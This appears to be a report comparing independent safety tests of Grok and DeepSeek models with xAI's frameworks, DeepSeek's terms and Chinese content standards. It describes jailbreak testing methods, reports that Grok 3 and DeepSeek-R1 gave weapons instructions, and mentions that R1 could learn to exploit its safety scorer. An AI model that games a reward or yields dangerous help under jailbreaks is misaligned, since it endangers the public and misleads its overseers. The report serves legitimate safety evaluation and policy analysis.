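# Independent safety tests of Grok and DeepSeek models compared with their developers' written rules

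## The two developers and how refusal is tested

Grok and DeepSeek are two families of large language models, which answer written requests with text or code. xAI, an American company founded by Elon Musk, makes Grok. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, makes the models of the same name and publishes their parameters, so anyone can download and run them. Both companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon, and have published statements about which requests the models should refuse. A refusal test measures how often a model declines such requests.

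In early 2025, security firms including Cisco and Adversa AI reported that Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1 readily gave harmful instructions. xAI promotes Grok as less restricted than its rivals, while DeepSeek applies strict political controls, so the similar reports raised the question of how well a developer's stated priorities predict what its models do.

### The models and their dates

xAI launched Grok 3 in a livestream late on Monday 17 February 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025). The company's own announcement, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), followed two days later. In it xAI mentioned a risk management framework from the week before, so the model had a written safety document behind it, though a very new one. xAI also wrote that Grok 3 was still in training and would change often over the next few months. A test from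 February 2025 may therefore describe a model that users no longer had by the summer.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 (xAI, *Grok 4*, 2025). A week later, Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that it had no model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests, limits and safeguards. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, so for six weeks outside testers had no card to compare their results with.

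The firm dates for the next two versions are those of their model cards. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November 2025, and its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) is dated 7 April 2026. By the time Grok 4.5 appeared on 8 July 2026, the company was calling itself SpaceXAI. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) explains that the new name came with the company's acquisition by SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Musk describing Grok 4.5 as "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August 2026. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) treats the names xAI and SpaceXAI as interchangeable. The company revised that card after five days and corrected several results, including the one on self-harm.

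The Chinese developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1, which shares V3's base model, in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. A revision, R1-0528, is named for the date 28 May 2025. V3.1 followed later in 2025, and V4 and V4.1 in 2026.

R1 did receive some safety training. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the developer's paper, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe building a scoring model from 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. They used its scores to reward R1 for safe answers. They applied rewards of this type only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage, because with longer use R1 could learn to exploit flaws in the scoring.

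### How a refusal test works

A tester first needs a list of requests that a model should refuse. HarmBench, a popular public list, contains 400 "behaviours" in seven categories, including cybercrime and misinformation. Cisco drew 50 of these at random for its test of R1. Developers often write their own lists. Guo and colleagues wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them all into English, which gave 1,120 questions. For Grok 4.1, xAI used an internal set of single messages that violate its own safety policy. That set is therefore designed to match the company's rule, whereas HarmBench's makers did not base their list on either developer's rules.

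Next the tester sends the requests to the model. A plain request makes no attempt to defeat the safeguards. In a jailbreak test, the tester alters the request or adds text around it to get the model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. Guo and colleagues randomly combined their questions with texts from a set of 2,232 jailbreak templates, whereas Cisco used an algorithm that searches for a working jailbreak automatically. Cisco also set the model's randomness to its minimum so that others could reproduce the answers. The system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions and comes before the user's conversation, can change the result considerably. xAI found that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests once the system prompt contained the refusal policy.

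Testers often use another language model to judge the answers, because having people read thousands of them is expensive. xAI used a separate model to decide whether Grok 4.1 had assisted or refused. Cisco detected refusals automatically and had people verify the jailbreaks. Guo and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label each answer as unsafe, safe (it engages with the question and warns of the risk) or a bare rejection. In a sample, GPT-4o's labels matched those of human judges more than 95% of the time.

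When the same team ran HarmBench, however, they found a smaller grading model unreliable and replaced it with GPT-4o, so HarmBench scores from different testers may not rest on the same standard of judgement. Scores also depend on how much text counts as the answer. With no outside filter, the same R1 model had a HarmBench safety score of 58.0 out of 100 with its written reasoning hidden and 35.0 with the reasoning included.

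The last step is to report a rate. For plain requests, this is usually the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. (xAI has also used other names for it, such as "response rate".) For jailbreaks, it is usually the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which at least one jailbreak got an answer. The two rates can differ greatly for the same model.

Suppose a bookshop runs an assistant that must never give away the ending of a novel. A tester asks openly how each of 100 novels ends, and the assistant reveals two endings, so its compliance rate is 2%. The tester then writes 20 roundabout versions of each question, and each version has a one in ten chance of working, independently of the others. For any one novel, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. The tester therefore learns about 88 of the 100 endings from the same assistant,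 an attack success rate of about 88%.

A tester who counted attempts instead of novels would report that same attack as 10%, or 200 successes in 2,000 tries. (Real attempts are not independent, since some requests are harder to unlock than others, but counting attempts would still give a lower rate.) Tests of these two developers' models differ in what they count. Cisco counts requests and reports the percentage of behaviours for which it found a jailbreak. In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI counts attacks and reports the share that obtained forbidden help. The same model could in principle have a very low rate by SpaceXAI's method and a high one by Cisco's.

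R1 also shows a wide gap on real requests. Guo and colleagues found that the model on its own gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the plain questions and 85.9% of those with jailbreak templates attached. They counted answers to the combined prompts and did not keep trying until one worked, so a persistent attacker would probably have succeeded more often.

### Three kinds of written rule

Comparing such rates with a developer's written statements requires knowing what kind of statement each one is. Some are rules for how the model should behave. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) describes a "basic refusal policy", under which the company's public models should decline requests that show clear intent to commit crimes with a risk of severe harm to others. A developer can train a model directly on such a rule. xAI trained Grok 4.20 on examples of reasoning about the refusal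 policy, and then on a mixture of harmless and harmful requests so that it would distinguish between them more accurately. DeepSeek has published eleven safety standards for answers in its hosted service, the app and programming interface that it runs itself.

Other rules apply to the user. SpaceXAI notes in the Grok 4.6 model card that use of the model is subject to an acceptable use policy. Such a policy lists what customers may not do with the product and gives the company grounds to act against those who do it anyway, but it contains no promise that the model will refuse. If a customer asks for something the policy forbids and the model supplies it, the customer has broken the policy, but the model has not necessarily broken any rule of its own.

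A numerical release threshold is a figure that a model's test results should stay below, or above, for the developer to release the model without further safeguards. It applies to the result over a whole set of questions, so no single bad answer can breach it. SpaceXAI treats its biology and chemistry tests of Grok 4.6 as threshold tests under the framework, and it ran most of them with the production safeguards switched off to measure what the model can do. A high score on those tests indicates dangerous knowledge, regardless of what the deployed model would refuse to answer.

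Adherence, the match between a model's behaviour and its developer's rule, therefore differs from the compliance rate, because a harmful answer breaks a rule only if the rule covers the request. For example, some HarmBench requests ask for the lyrics of copyrighted songs. R1 tends to provide them, and Guo and colleagues attribute much of its poor score to questions of this sort. None of DeepSeek's eleven standards mentions copyright, although one requires compliance with local law and might cover it. xAI's basic refusal policy has a condition of severe harm to others, so it would hardly apply to song lyrics.

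Rules based on intent cause more trouble than rules based on subject matter. If a rule tells the model to decline requests that show clear intent to commit a crime, a request disguised as legitimate work may fall outside the rule as well as get past the model. The answer can then be dangerous without breaking the rule. Conversely, a model could break DeepSeek's standards with an answer that most people would find merely foolish, because the standards forbid predictions of earthquakes or market crashes within the next six months.

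A developer's rules can also require a model to answer some requests. xAI says it trains Grok to refuse "without over-refusing sensitive or controversial queries". A model that declined every message would violate that aim but score perfectly on a list of harmful requests, so testers can detect over-refusal only by including requests that the model should answer. XSTest, another public list, pairs unsafe requests with harmless ones that an overcautious model might refuse.

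### Downloaded weights and the hosted service

A further complication with DeepSeek is that "R1" can mean either the model alone, which is available as open weights, or DeepSeek's hosted service, which adds a filter. According to Guo and colleagues, the service compares each user message with a list of keywords. When a message matches, the service sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 with the eleven standards and an instruction to check the answer against them. Depending on the result of this check, the service may withdraw the exchange.

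The filter makes an enormous difference in the developer's own figures, which come from its 1,120 questions and the jailbreak versions of them.

| DeepSeek-R1 | Unsafe answers, plain | Unsafe answers, jailbreak | Rejections, plain | Rejections, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| With the service's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |

On HarmBench, the safety score rose from 35.0 to 89.3. The filtered service gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than it did to plain questions. Judging by the rejection columns, the jailbreak texts probably triggered the filter, which then blocked nearly everything. The team attached jailbreak texts from a fixed set, so the low rate of unsafe answers does not show how well the filter would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

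These are DeepSeek's results for its own product, and some of the comparison data in the same safety report date from April 2025, so they do not prove how the service behaved in the week when R1 became famous. They do show that tests of the downloaded model and the app can give different results without either being wrong. Guo and colleagues tested rival models as complete services, filters included, so comparing R1 without its filter to OpenAI's o1 is not like for like. But anyone who runs R1 on their own machines gets the model without a filter unless they add one, as DeepSeek recommends. They can also train the model further, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge could weaken its built-in protections.

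Grok has a milder version of the same problem, because xAI's safeguards depend on how a user reaches the model. xAI gave separate results for Grok 4 on the web and through its programming interface. Grok 4.1 had input filters for a few subjects, such as biological and chemical weapons. For Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI writes that extra filters operate on "some deployment surfaces". At release, the model was available through the programming interface, coding tools, office add-ins and outside gateways. The consumer apps were to follow later, so a tester who used the programming interface that August had not tested the product people would later use on X.

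## What xAI says Grok should refuse

### Two drafts in February 2025

On 10 February 2025, a week before it launched Grok 3, xAI published a draft *Risk Management Framework*. The company wrote that it trains Grok to "robustly refuse" requests for help with highly injurious malicious use. It was mainly concerned with requests that carry a foreseeable risk of more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars of damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Such requests would trigger "heightened safeguards". xAI gave refusal training and filters as examples but did not commit to particular safeguards.

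The draft left open how well the safeguards had to work. xAI listed six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and gave the threshold for each as "X%", with an illustrative number in brackets. For the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory skills, that number was 15%. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the test, and the best language models of January 2025 had already reached 35.4%. xAI also did not specify whether a model should take the tests with its safeguards on, which would allow it to stay under the limit by refusing to answer rather than by lacking the knowledge.

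The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development". xAI mentioned it in the Grok 3 announcement, but it covered neither Grok 3 nor Grok 4, which both began training around September 2024, according to dates that xAI disclosed at the end of 2025. The harmful answers that security firms obtained from Grok 3 in the month of the announcement therefore did not breach the draft.

On 20 February xAI published a second draft, which kept the wording on refusal and the blank thresholds but added an exception. The first draft had allowed Grok to answer dangerous requests only from vetted users, such as outside safety auditors. The second also allowed it to answer anyone if the information was already "readily and easily available", for instance through an internet search. This makes the rule harder to test, because a tester who gets a dangerous answer must also judge how easily a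 search engine would have produced it. That requires judgement because scattered facts become more useful once a model has collected and ordered them.

Both drafts promised an updated version within three months. It took more than six, and xAI released Grok 4 in the meantime.

### The framework of August 2025

xAI (2025) issued the finished *Risk Management Framework* on 20 August, the date that also stands on the Grok 4 model card. Its first safeguard is the basic refusal policy, with its two conditions of clear criminal intent and a risk of severe harm to others. In the model card, xAI worded the policy slightly differently. There the harm must be "severe, imminent", and the examples include violent crime, child sexual exploitation, fraud and hacking. Fraud is rarely an imminent danger to anyone in the usual sense, so the examples suggest a broader rule than the definition does.

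xAI acknowledged the weak point of this policy in the card itself. A model sees very little of a user's situation, and the company wrote that it is often difficult to tell bad intent from curiosity. It also admitted that earlier generations of Grok had been willing to facilitate serious criminal activity, which supports what outside testers had reported about Grok 3. The framework of the same date contains a more comfortable claim, that xAI's models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests" even without safety-specific training data. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the natural tendency is a weak one.

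For the gravest risks the framework adds a second layer that does not depend on intent. The heightened safeguards apply to any request with a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of leading to large-scale violence, terrorism or the use of weapons of mass destruction. For biological and chemical weapons, xAI named five steps with which its models should not give detailed or substantial help:

- planning, meaning ideas for creating a pathogen or chemical weapon that could cause severe harm
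- circumvention of the controls on restricted supplies and equipment
- materials, meaning how to acquire or produce pathogens and chemicals on official control lists
- theory, meaning how certain traits of a pathogen, such as its transmissibility, work or can be altered
- methods, meaning laboratory procedures specific to pathogens that infect animals

xAI chose these steps with specialists from SecureBio (a biosecurity non-profit), the research institute RAND, the American standards agency NIST and the Engineering Biology Research Consortium. AI-powered filters watch conversations for matching content and return a short refusal. Because they go by subject, they should stop an honest virologist and a would-be attacker alike, unless the virologist is a vetted user. The exception for readily available information remained, though xAI now wrote that it "may selectively allow" such answers. It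 also added large business customers under contract to its examples of trusted users.

xAI gave no comparable list for other dangers. To prevent misuse for cyberattacks, it relied only on the basic refusal policy, citing outside assessments that had placed its models below a human professional at realistic hacking tasks. It judged the nuclear and radiological risk acceptable because governments tightly control the sensitive information and materials.

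xAI replaced the six blank thresholds with a limit on how many restricted questions a model answers. With SecureBio, it had built an internal set of harmless and restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and it would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. This limits the model's answers, whereas the draft's figures could be read as limits on its knowledge. The new criterion suited a model like Grok 4, which scored far above the draft's illustrative figures when its safeguards were removed.

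The 1 in 20 limit is less demanding than it may look. It applies only to biology and chemistry, so a model could comply with every request for help with fraud and still meet it. It is also an average, so a model that answered the same four restricted questions out of every hundred would pass, even if those four were the most dangerous in the set. The set includes harmless questions, but xAI put no limit on how many of them a model may refuse. xAI also allowed for exceptions to its benchmarks, writing that the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies. Its example was a model with strong hacking skills that is given to trusted parties and helps defenders more than attackers.

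### AI Lab Watch's criticism

AI Lab Watch, a watchdog that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, criticised the August framework within two weeks. Most of its objections concerned the risk of losing control of an AI system, for which xAI's only numerical criterion was that a model should lie in fewer than half the cases on an honesty test. (The breach by Grok Code Fast 1 that Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported that autumn concerned this honesty criterion and not refusals.)

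On misuse, AI Lab Watch noted that xAI had not said whether the limit of 1 in 20 holds when users try jailbreaks. Even if it does, a low answer rate on a fixed set of questions is weak evidence of how the model responds to real users. Someone who finds one jailbreak that works on everything can use it every time, even if the model resists most other attacks. AI Lab Watch wanted xAI to let skilled people attack the safeguards, to publish the results, and to plan how to detect new attacks and respond quickly.

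AI Lab Watch also tried the model and found that, about a week after the framework appeared, Grok 4 still complied with a plain request for instructions for making a chemical weapon. Some days later it no longer did. The model card had reported that Grok 4 answered practically no harmful requests. AI Lab Watch suggested that xAI's test questions might all state their harmful purpose, unlike real users' questions. The card gives this some support, since xAI describes the questions there as "demonstrating clear intent" to commit crimes. If so, a model could score almost perfectly on xAI's test and still answer a neutrally worded question about a nerve agent. AI Lab Watch's trial was informal and used a single request, so it is slight evidence about Grok 4 in general. The objections to the threshold do not depend on the trial, because anyone can check them against the framework's text.

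xAI's later frameworks do not mention the criticism. In December the company repeated the 1-in-20 criterion word for word, again without specifying whether it covers jailbreaks. It did add red-teaming (attacks by testers who look for weaknesses), real-time monitoring and alerts as ways of spotting serious incidents, which goes some way towards the plan for detecting attacks that AI Lab Watch had asked for.

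### From December 2025 to June 2026

In the version of 30 December 2025, xAI renamed the document *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* but kept the August rules on refusal. The main changes relate to California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September, which, as Drew explains, requires the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies. xAI states that the document complies with the act, and it has adopted the act's definition of catastrophic risk. The casualty threshold changed from a hundred deaths to death or serious injury for more than fifty people, while the damage threshold remained a billion dollars.

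The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 differs much more. In it, xAI (2026) says it trains and instructs its public models to decline requests showing clear intent to engage in "criminal or dual-use activity". This wording drops the condition of severe harm to others and adds dual-use activity. "Dual-use" usually describes knowledge or equipment with both peaceful and harmful uses, which includes much of vaccine research and computer security. Taken literally, the sentence would have Grok decline requests from a vaccine researcher who states her purpose clearly.

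xAI probably does not mean this. The sentence stands in a passage on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where "dual-use" may be loose shorthand for weapons work. Six weeks later, in the Grok 4.6 model card, SpaceXAI gave its goal as preserving legitimate uses of the model, and named scientific research and the hardening of critical infrastructure among them. A tester who took the June wording at face value would count many answers as breaches that the company evidently wants its model to give.

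| Version | Grok should decline | Stronger safeguards apply to | Readily available information | Limit on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 (draft) | Help with highly injurious malicious use | Requests with a foreseeable risk of mass harm | No exception | Left for later |
| 20 February 2025 (draft) | Same | Same | Exempt | Left for later |
| 20 August 2025 | Clear intent to commit crimes that risk severe harm to others | Same | May be exempt | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions |
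| 30 December 2025 | Same | Same | May be exempt | Same |
| 30 June 2026 | Clear intent to engage in criminal or dual-use activity | Requests that demonstrate intent to develop, use or spread weapons of mass destruction | No exception | None |

The June version drops the numerical thresholds for both restricted questions and honesty. xAI still refers to thresholds, risk tiers and a margin of security, but gives no figures for them. The list of restricted steps is also gone, though xAI still says it identifies critical steps and blocks progress through them. In other respects the text is stricter. xAI has removed the clause that allowed benefits to outweigh a bad benchmark result, and now commits to releasing a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Outsiders cannot check that determination without published figures. A company has some reason to keep numbers out of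 a published policy that the law holds it to, but xAI does not explain the omission, and the June text also adopts the vocabulary of a European code of practice, which the earlier versions did not use.

xAI also made a less conspicuous change to which requests trigger its stronger safeguards. Up to December, they applied to requests that could foreseeably lead to harm. As of June, they apply to requests that demonstrate the user's intent. xAI's own example, asking for help making common chemical warfare agents, would arguably qualify whatever reason the user gave. Under the written rule, a good cover story is now more likely to keep the safeguards from applying to less obvious requests. xAI moved in the opposite direction on cyberattacks. It now accepts that advanced models can give attackers meaningful help, and it lists filters and monitoring alongside refusal training.

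### Rules for users

Unlike the drafts, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force from 2 January that year, covered Grok 3. It lets customers use the service "as you see fit" if they comply with the law, do not harm people or property, and respect the company's guardrails. It forbids using the service to develop biological or chemical weapons. xAI therefore already had this rule when Grok 3 gave out weapons instructions in February 2025, but the rule applied to customers rather than to the model.

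The policy dated 14 August 2026 appears under another company name, SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI (2026) drops the words "as you see fit" and adds a lot of detail, including explicit bans on digitally undressing real people and on forging documents. It keeps the ban on weapons development and the aim to "maximize your control" over how the service is used. That aim is the closest either policy comes to promising few restrictions.

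Both policies forbid users to bypass the safeguards unless they belong to an official red team or have the company's consent. The 2026 policy also explicitly forbids jailbreaking. xAI's *Terms of Service* for business customers also prohibit tools that probe, scan or "benchmark" the services. Much of the independent testing of Grok seems to need xAI's permission under these terms, and testers who proceed without it risk losing their accounts.

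Users can download Grok 2's weights and run the model without an account. xAI's licence allows commercial use only if users follow the policy's guardrails. The same clause allows non-commercial and research use without that condition.

### The published system prompts

xAI adds a safeguard that outsiders can partly read. It puts the basic refusal policy into Grok's system prompt, along with a warning about jailbreaks, and xAI publishes the prompts of its consumer products. The safety instructions in these prompts tell Grok not to assist with requests that clearly intend to engage in a list of forbidden activities, and they take priority over anything that comes later in the conversation. The test of clear intent is therefore part of the text that the model works from, as well as a phrase in a policy document.

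The published prompts are not a complete record. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an xAI co-founder as saying that the company leaves its prompts unprotected so users can see what it asks Grok to do. But in July 2025, xAI blamed a run of antisemitic posts by Grok partly on an instruction telling Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and Willison could not find that text in the history of the published prompts. He concluded that xAI's manual process for publishing them was inadequate. In February 2025, users had found another instruction, which told Grok 3 to avoid sources that say Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* contrasts this instruction with the model's apparent permissiveness on most other subjects, including weapons of mass destruction.

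### Whether the two aims conflict

xAI's promises of openness are mostly about truth and debate. Musk called Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking", and the June 2026 framework describes the company's mission in the same words. Another of Grok's system prompts from July 2025 told the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them well. The Grok 4.6 card adds a promise about service, that SpaceXAI will never quietly hand a user over to a weaker model. None of this commits the company to answering questions about weapons, and every framework and user policy it has published points the other way.

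In the model cards for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, xAI writes about not "over-refusing sensitive or controversial queries". This appears to refer to political questions, because xAI uses almost the same words in the Grok 4 card when it discusses political objectivity, with examples such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals. A model can discuss that question freely and still refuse to explain how to culture a pathogen, so avoiding over-refusal does not conflict with refusing openly harmful requests. xAI therefore cannot plausibly defend a plain answer to such a request about nerve agents as a consequence of free debate.

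The aims of refusing harmful requests and answering honest ones conflict when the user's purpose is unclear. Suppose someone writes that he is a locksmith and asks how to open a certain model of safe. A rule based on subject matter would refuse everyone who asks this, including honest locksmiths. A rule based on clear intent would let him have the answer, but it would also help a burglar who falsely claims to be a locksmith. If xAI penalises the model for refusing honest locksmiths, the burglar's lie becomes more likely to work. xAI counts this kind of precision as a success, reporting in the Grok 4 card that reasoning about the policy led the model to refuse only requests with a clear intent to commit harm.

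The wording of the intent rule also changed between documents. In the August 2025 framework, the rule applies only when there is a risk of severe harm, while the Grok 4.1 and 4.20 cards require only clear intent to violate the law. Under the cards, Grok should refuse to help someone who openly asks how to dodge a bus fare. The framework in force at the same time did not require that refusal, because fare dodging threatens nobody with severe harm.

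Whether an answer breaks xAI's rules therefore depends on the subject of the request as well as its disguise. The frameworks of August and December 2025 filter by topic, so Grok should refuse a request for a restricted pathogen method whatever reason the user gives, unless the user is vetted or the information is easy to find. Only the intent rule covers fraud, so Grok could help with a well-disguised fraud request without breaking any written rule.

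## What DeepSeek says its models should refuse, and what Chinese rules require

xAI has published several documents on what Grok should decline. DeepSeek has written mostly about what its customers may not do, and the most detailed rules on what its service must refuse come from the Chinese state.

### Rules for users

DeepSeek's (2026) *Terms of Use*, last updated on 27 March 2026, forbid customers to use the service for content that glorifies violence or terrorism, exploits minors, is pornographic or gives instructions for a criminal offence. Some of the bans are much broader, such as the one on content that may "embarrass or upset another". Another clause bans use for "dangerous purposes" that may seriously harm health, society or the economy. Ropes & Gray's *DeepSeek* (2025), a law firm's note for business customers, quotes this clause from the January 2025 terms, so it was already in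 the terms when outsiders first tested R1.

The terms do not name any political category, but they forbid uses that violate "laws and regulations, regulatory policies", which could include Chinese restrictions on political speech.

Like xAI's acceptable use policy, these rules bind the customer and contain no promise that the model will refuse. DeepSeek holds users responsible for both their inputs and the outputs they receive. It may close the accounts of users who break the terms, and it may report suspected crimes to the authorities. It also reserves the right to filter content "to fulfill legal and compliance requirements", but does not say what the filter should block.

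Programmers who build products on DeepSeek's interface accept a second set of terms. In the version of 20 January 2025, DeepSeek (2025) carries over the rules for users and describes the interface as a "neutral" basic service that cannot determine what it is used for. Programmers are responsible for the finished product and must manage its users and guard against misuse and "public opinion" risks. Another edition, DeepSeek's *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026), in which the company calls itself "DSeek", took effect on 29 April 2026. In a separate user agreement, DeepSeek requires people to register under their real names, whereas the *Terms of Use* accept an email address.

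DeepSeek's *Terms of Use* forbid attacks on the company's models and unauthorised attempts to test its software for vulnerabilities, and a jailbreak might count as either. Ropes & Gray says a clause against unfair competition could also be read as a ban on benchmarking. Anyone who tests the hosted service without permission therefore runs a similar risk to Grok's testers, but DeepSeek's testers can avoid it by downloading the model.

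### Licences for the downloaded models

R1's code and weights are both under the MIT License, according to its code page, which contributors cite in *DeepSeek-R1*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum. The license lets anyone use, change and sell the material if they keep the copyright notice, and it forbids no particular use.

DeepSeek attached no list of forbidden uses to R1, although it had included one in the original licence for V3 a month earlier. According to The Day After AI's *What You Need to Know About DeepSeek AI’s License and Its Restrictions*, the forbidden uses included exploiting children, spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others, and generating "inappropriate content subject to applicable regulatory requirements".

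DeepSeek took the same approach with V4 as with R1. The April 2026 model card for V4 (DeepSeek, 2026) has a row headed "Acceptable Use Policy". The entry refers API customers to the platform's terms. For people who download the model, it names only the MIT License, which is not a use policy. According to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, the later official release of V4 Pro is also under the MIT License, although people who try it on NVIDIA's servers must accept NVIDIA's terms as well. Someone who asks a downloaded copy of V4 for help with a crime may therefore break the law without breaking any DeepSeek rule.

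### Whether any document tells the model what to refuse

The V4 model card describes the model's architecture, licences, intended uses and training data. It contains no refusal rules, safety test results or release thresholds. As of October 2026, the terms of use, the interface terms and the MIT License contain none of these either. None of these documents is a behaviour specification, which sets out how a developer's model should respond to different kinds of request.

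DeepSeek has published no equivalent of xAI's basic refusal policy that testers could compare with the answers of a downloaded copy of R1. The closest is the list of eleven safety standards in DeepSeek's paper on R1. Those standards cover answers rather than customers, but they are instructions for the hosted service's filter. R1 itself received safety training that used the labels "safe" and "unsafe", which must have reflected some idea of what to refuse.

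### The Chinese content rules

China's main rules for chatbots are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Seven government bodies issued them in July 2023, and they took effect that August. The AGORA archive has an unofficial English translation. Article 4 requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It also bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism, advocates terrorism, or promotes ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity, as well as "fake and harmful information". Other clauses cover discrimination, intellectual property, physical and mental well-being, and privacy.

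Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content. DeepSeek's terms make users responsible for outputs, but a contract with its users does not remove the company's duties to the state. When a provider discovers illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop the output, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities.

Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state. The final text is narrower than the April 2023 draft, which would have required an assessment of every service offered to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

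A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, gives the figures that the Measures lack. It took effect on 1 November 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard divides the risks into 31 types in five groups and calls for providers to write a bank of questions that their model should refuse.

| Group | Types of risk | Examples | Minimum number of refusal questions |
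|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, terrorism, violence, pornography | 20 for each type |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 20 for each type |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, trade secrets | None |
| Rights of other people | 7 | Physical and mental health, reputation, privacy | None |
| Specialised services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers, for example in medicine | None |

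Political content and ordinary harms therefore share the first group, and an assessor who saw only a provider's total score could not tell how its model did on each. Weapons, hacking and fraud, which are prominent in Western tests, have no entries of their own. A request for help making a nerve agent might come under terrorism, national security or the catch-all entry for other illegal content. It might equally come under harm to health, which the refusal questions need not cover. A provider could meet the minimum without writing any questions about chemical weapons.

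### The refusal tests and their pass marks

The standard requires a model to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to elicit illegal content, and to answer all others. This resembles xAI's test of clear intent, and it also leaves unclear whether a model should refuse disguised requests.

Providers prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set must include at least 20 questions each on China's system, beliefs, history, "heroic martyrs", gender, age and health. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each set. The model should refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second.

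Suppose a provider writes 500 questions that its model should refuse, 20 of them about promoting terrorism, and an assessor draws 300 at random. The model must refuse at least 285, so it may answer up to 15. On average, the sample will contain 300 × 20/500 = 12 questions about terrorism. A model that answered all 12 and refused everything else would score 96% and pass. It would fail only if the sample contained more than 15 terrorism questions, which most samples would not.

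The same arithmetic applies to questions that the model should answer. A model that refused all 20 questions about China's system, and no others, would usually stay within the limit of 15 refusals, but one that refused to discuss China at all would fail because so many of the required subjects are Chinese.

In a separate test of answer content, assessors ask the model at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of its answers must be free of all 31 risks. The standard defines "model-generated content" as the model's output before any other processing, so on a literal reading a provider cannot pass this test by adding a filter. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of DeepSeek's own plain questions. That is well above the 10% the standard allows, but the two sets of questions differ, and R1 came out before the standard.

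Providers must also monitor what users type for "malicious input attacks", but assessors check this by reading the provider's documents and logs. The standard sets no minimum score for resistance to jailbreaks, so a service could meet all its numerical requirements and still have a very high attack success rate.

It is unclear how binding these figures are. A standards catalogue classes *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) as recommended, not compulsory. The 90% mark is in the main text, but the two refusal marks are in an appendix headed "for reference". According to its introduction, the standard supports the filing and evaluation of services, which gives companies a practical reason to follow it. In a note to its translation, CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, given how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

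The state issued the standard on 25 April 2025, three months after R1's release. In January, only the technical document on which the drafters based the standard existed, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* of February 2024. V4 appeared after the standard took effect. By then DeepSeek almost certainly knew about the standard, since one of its companies is among the drafting organisations, along with Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

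### The hosted service and the downloaded weights

The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. Offering a model through a programming interface counts as a service, so they cover DeepSeek's interface as well as its app when it serves the public there. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public.

The Chinese rules do not mention published weights. The natural reading is that uploading weights is not in itself a service, and that a person who runs R1 privately is not a provider. A company that downloads R1 and builds a public chatbot for mainland users would be a provider, with all the duties described above. This is an inference from the text, and a Chinese regulator might disagree.

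A provider can still have duties when its model runs on the user's own device. For services on phones and similar devices, the standard requires a security module that checks answers against a keyword library and receives updates whenever the device is online. These rules depend on a provider to activate and maintain the service, so they fit a phone maker's assistant much better than a model file that anyone can copy.

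The keyword library also helps explain DeepSeek's filter, which starts from a keyword list. Under the standard, the library should contain at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each type of risk in the first group and at least 100 for each type of discrimination, and should be updated weekly. DeepSeek may keep its list mainly to comply with the law, which would be consistent with the reason it gives for filtering in its terms.

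The Measures do not cover a service offered only to users outside mainland China, but DeepSeek may find it simpler to run one filter for everyone. Its terms say only that functions "may vary in different jurisdictions", so a tester in California cannot tell from them whether the app there is filtered to meet Chinese pass marks.

### DeepSeek's own claims

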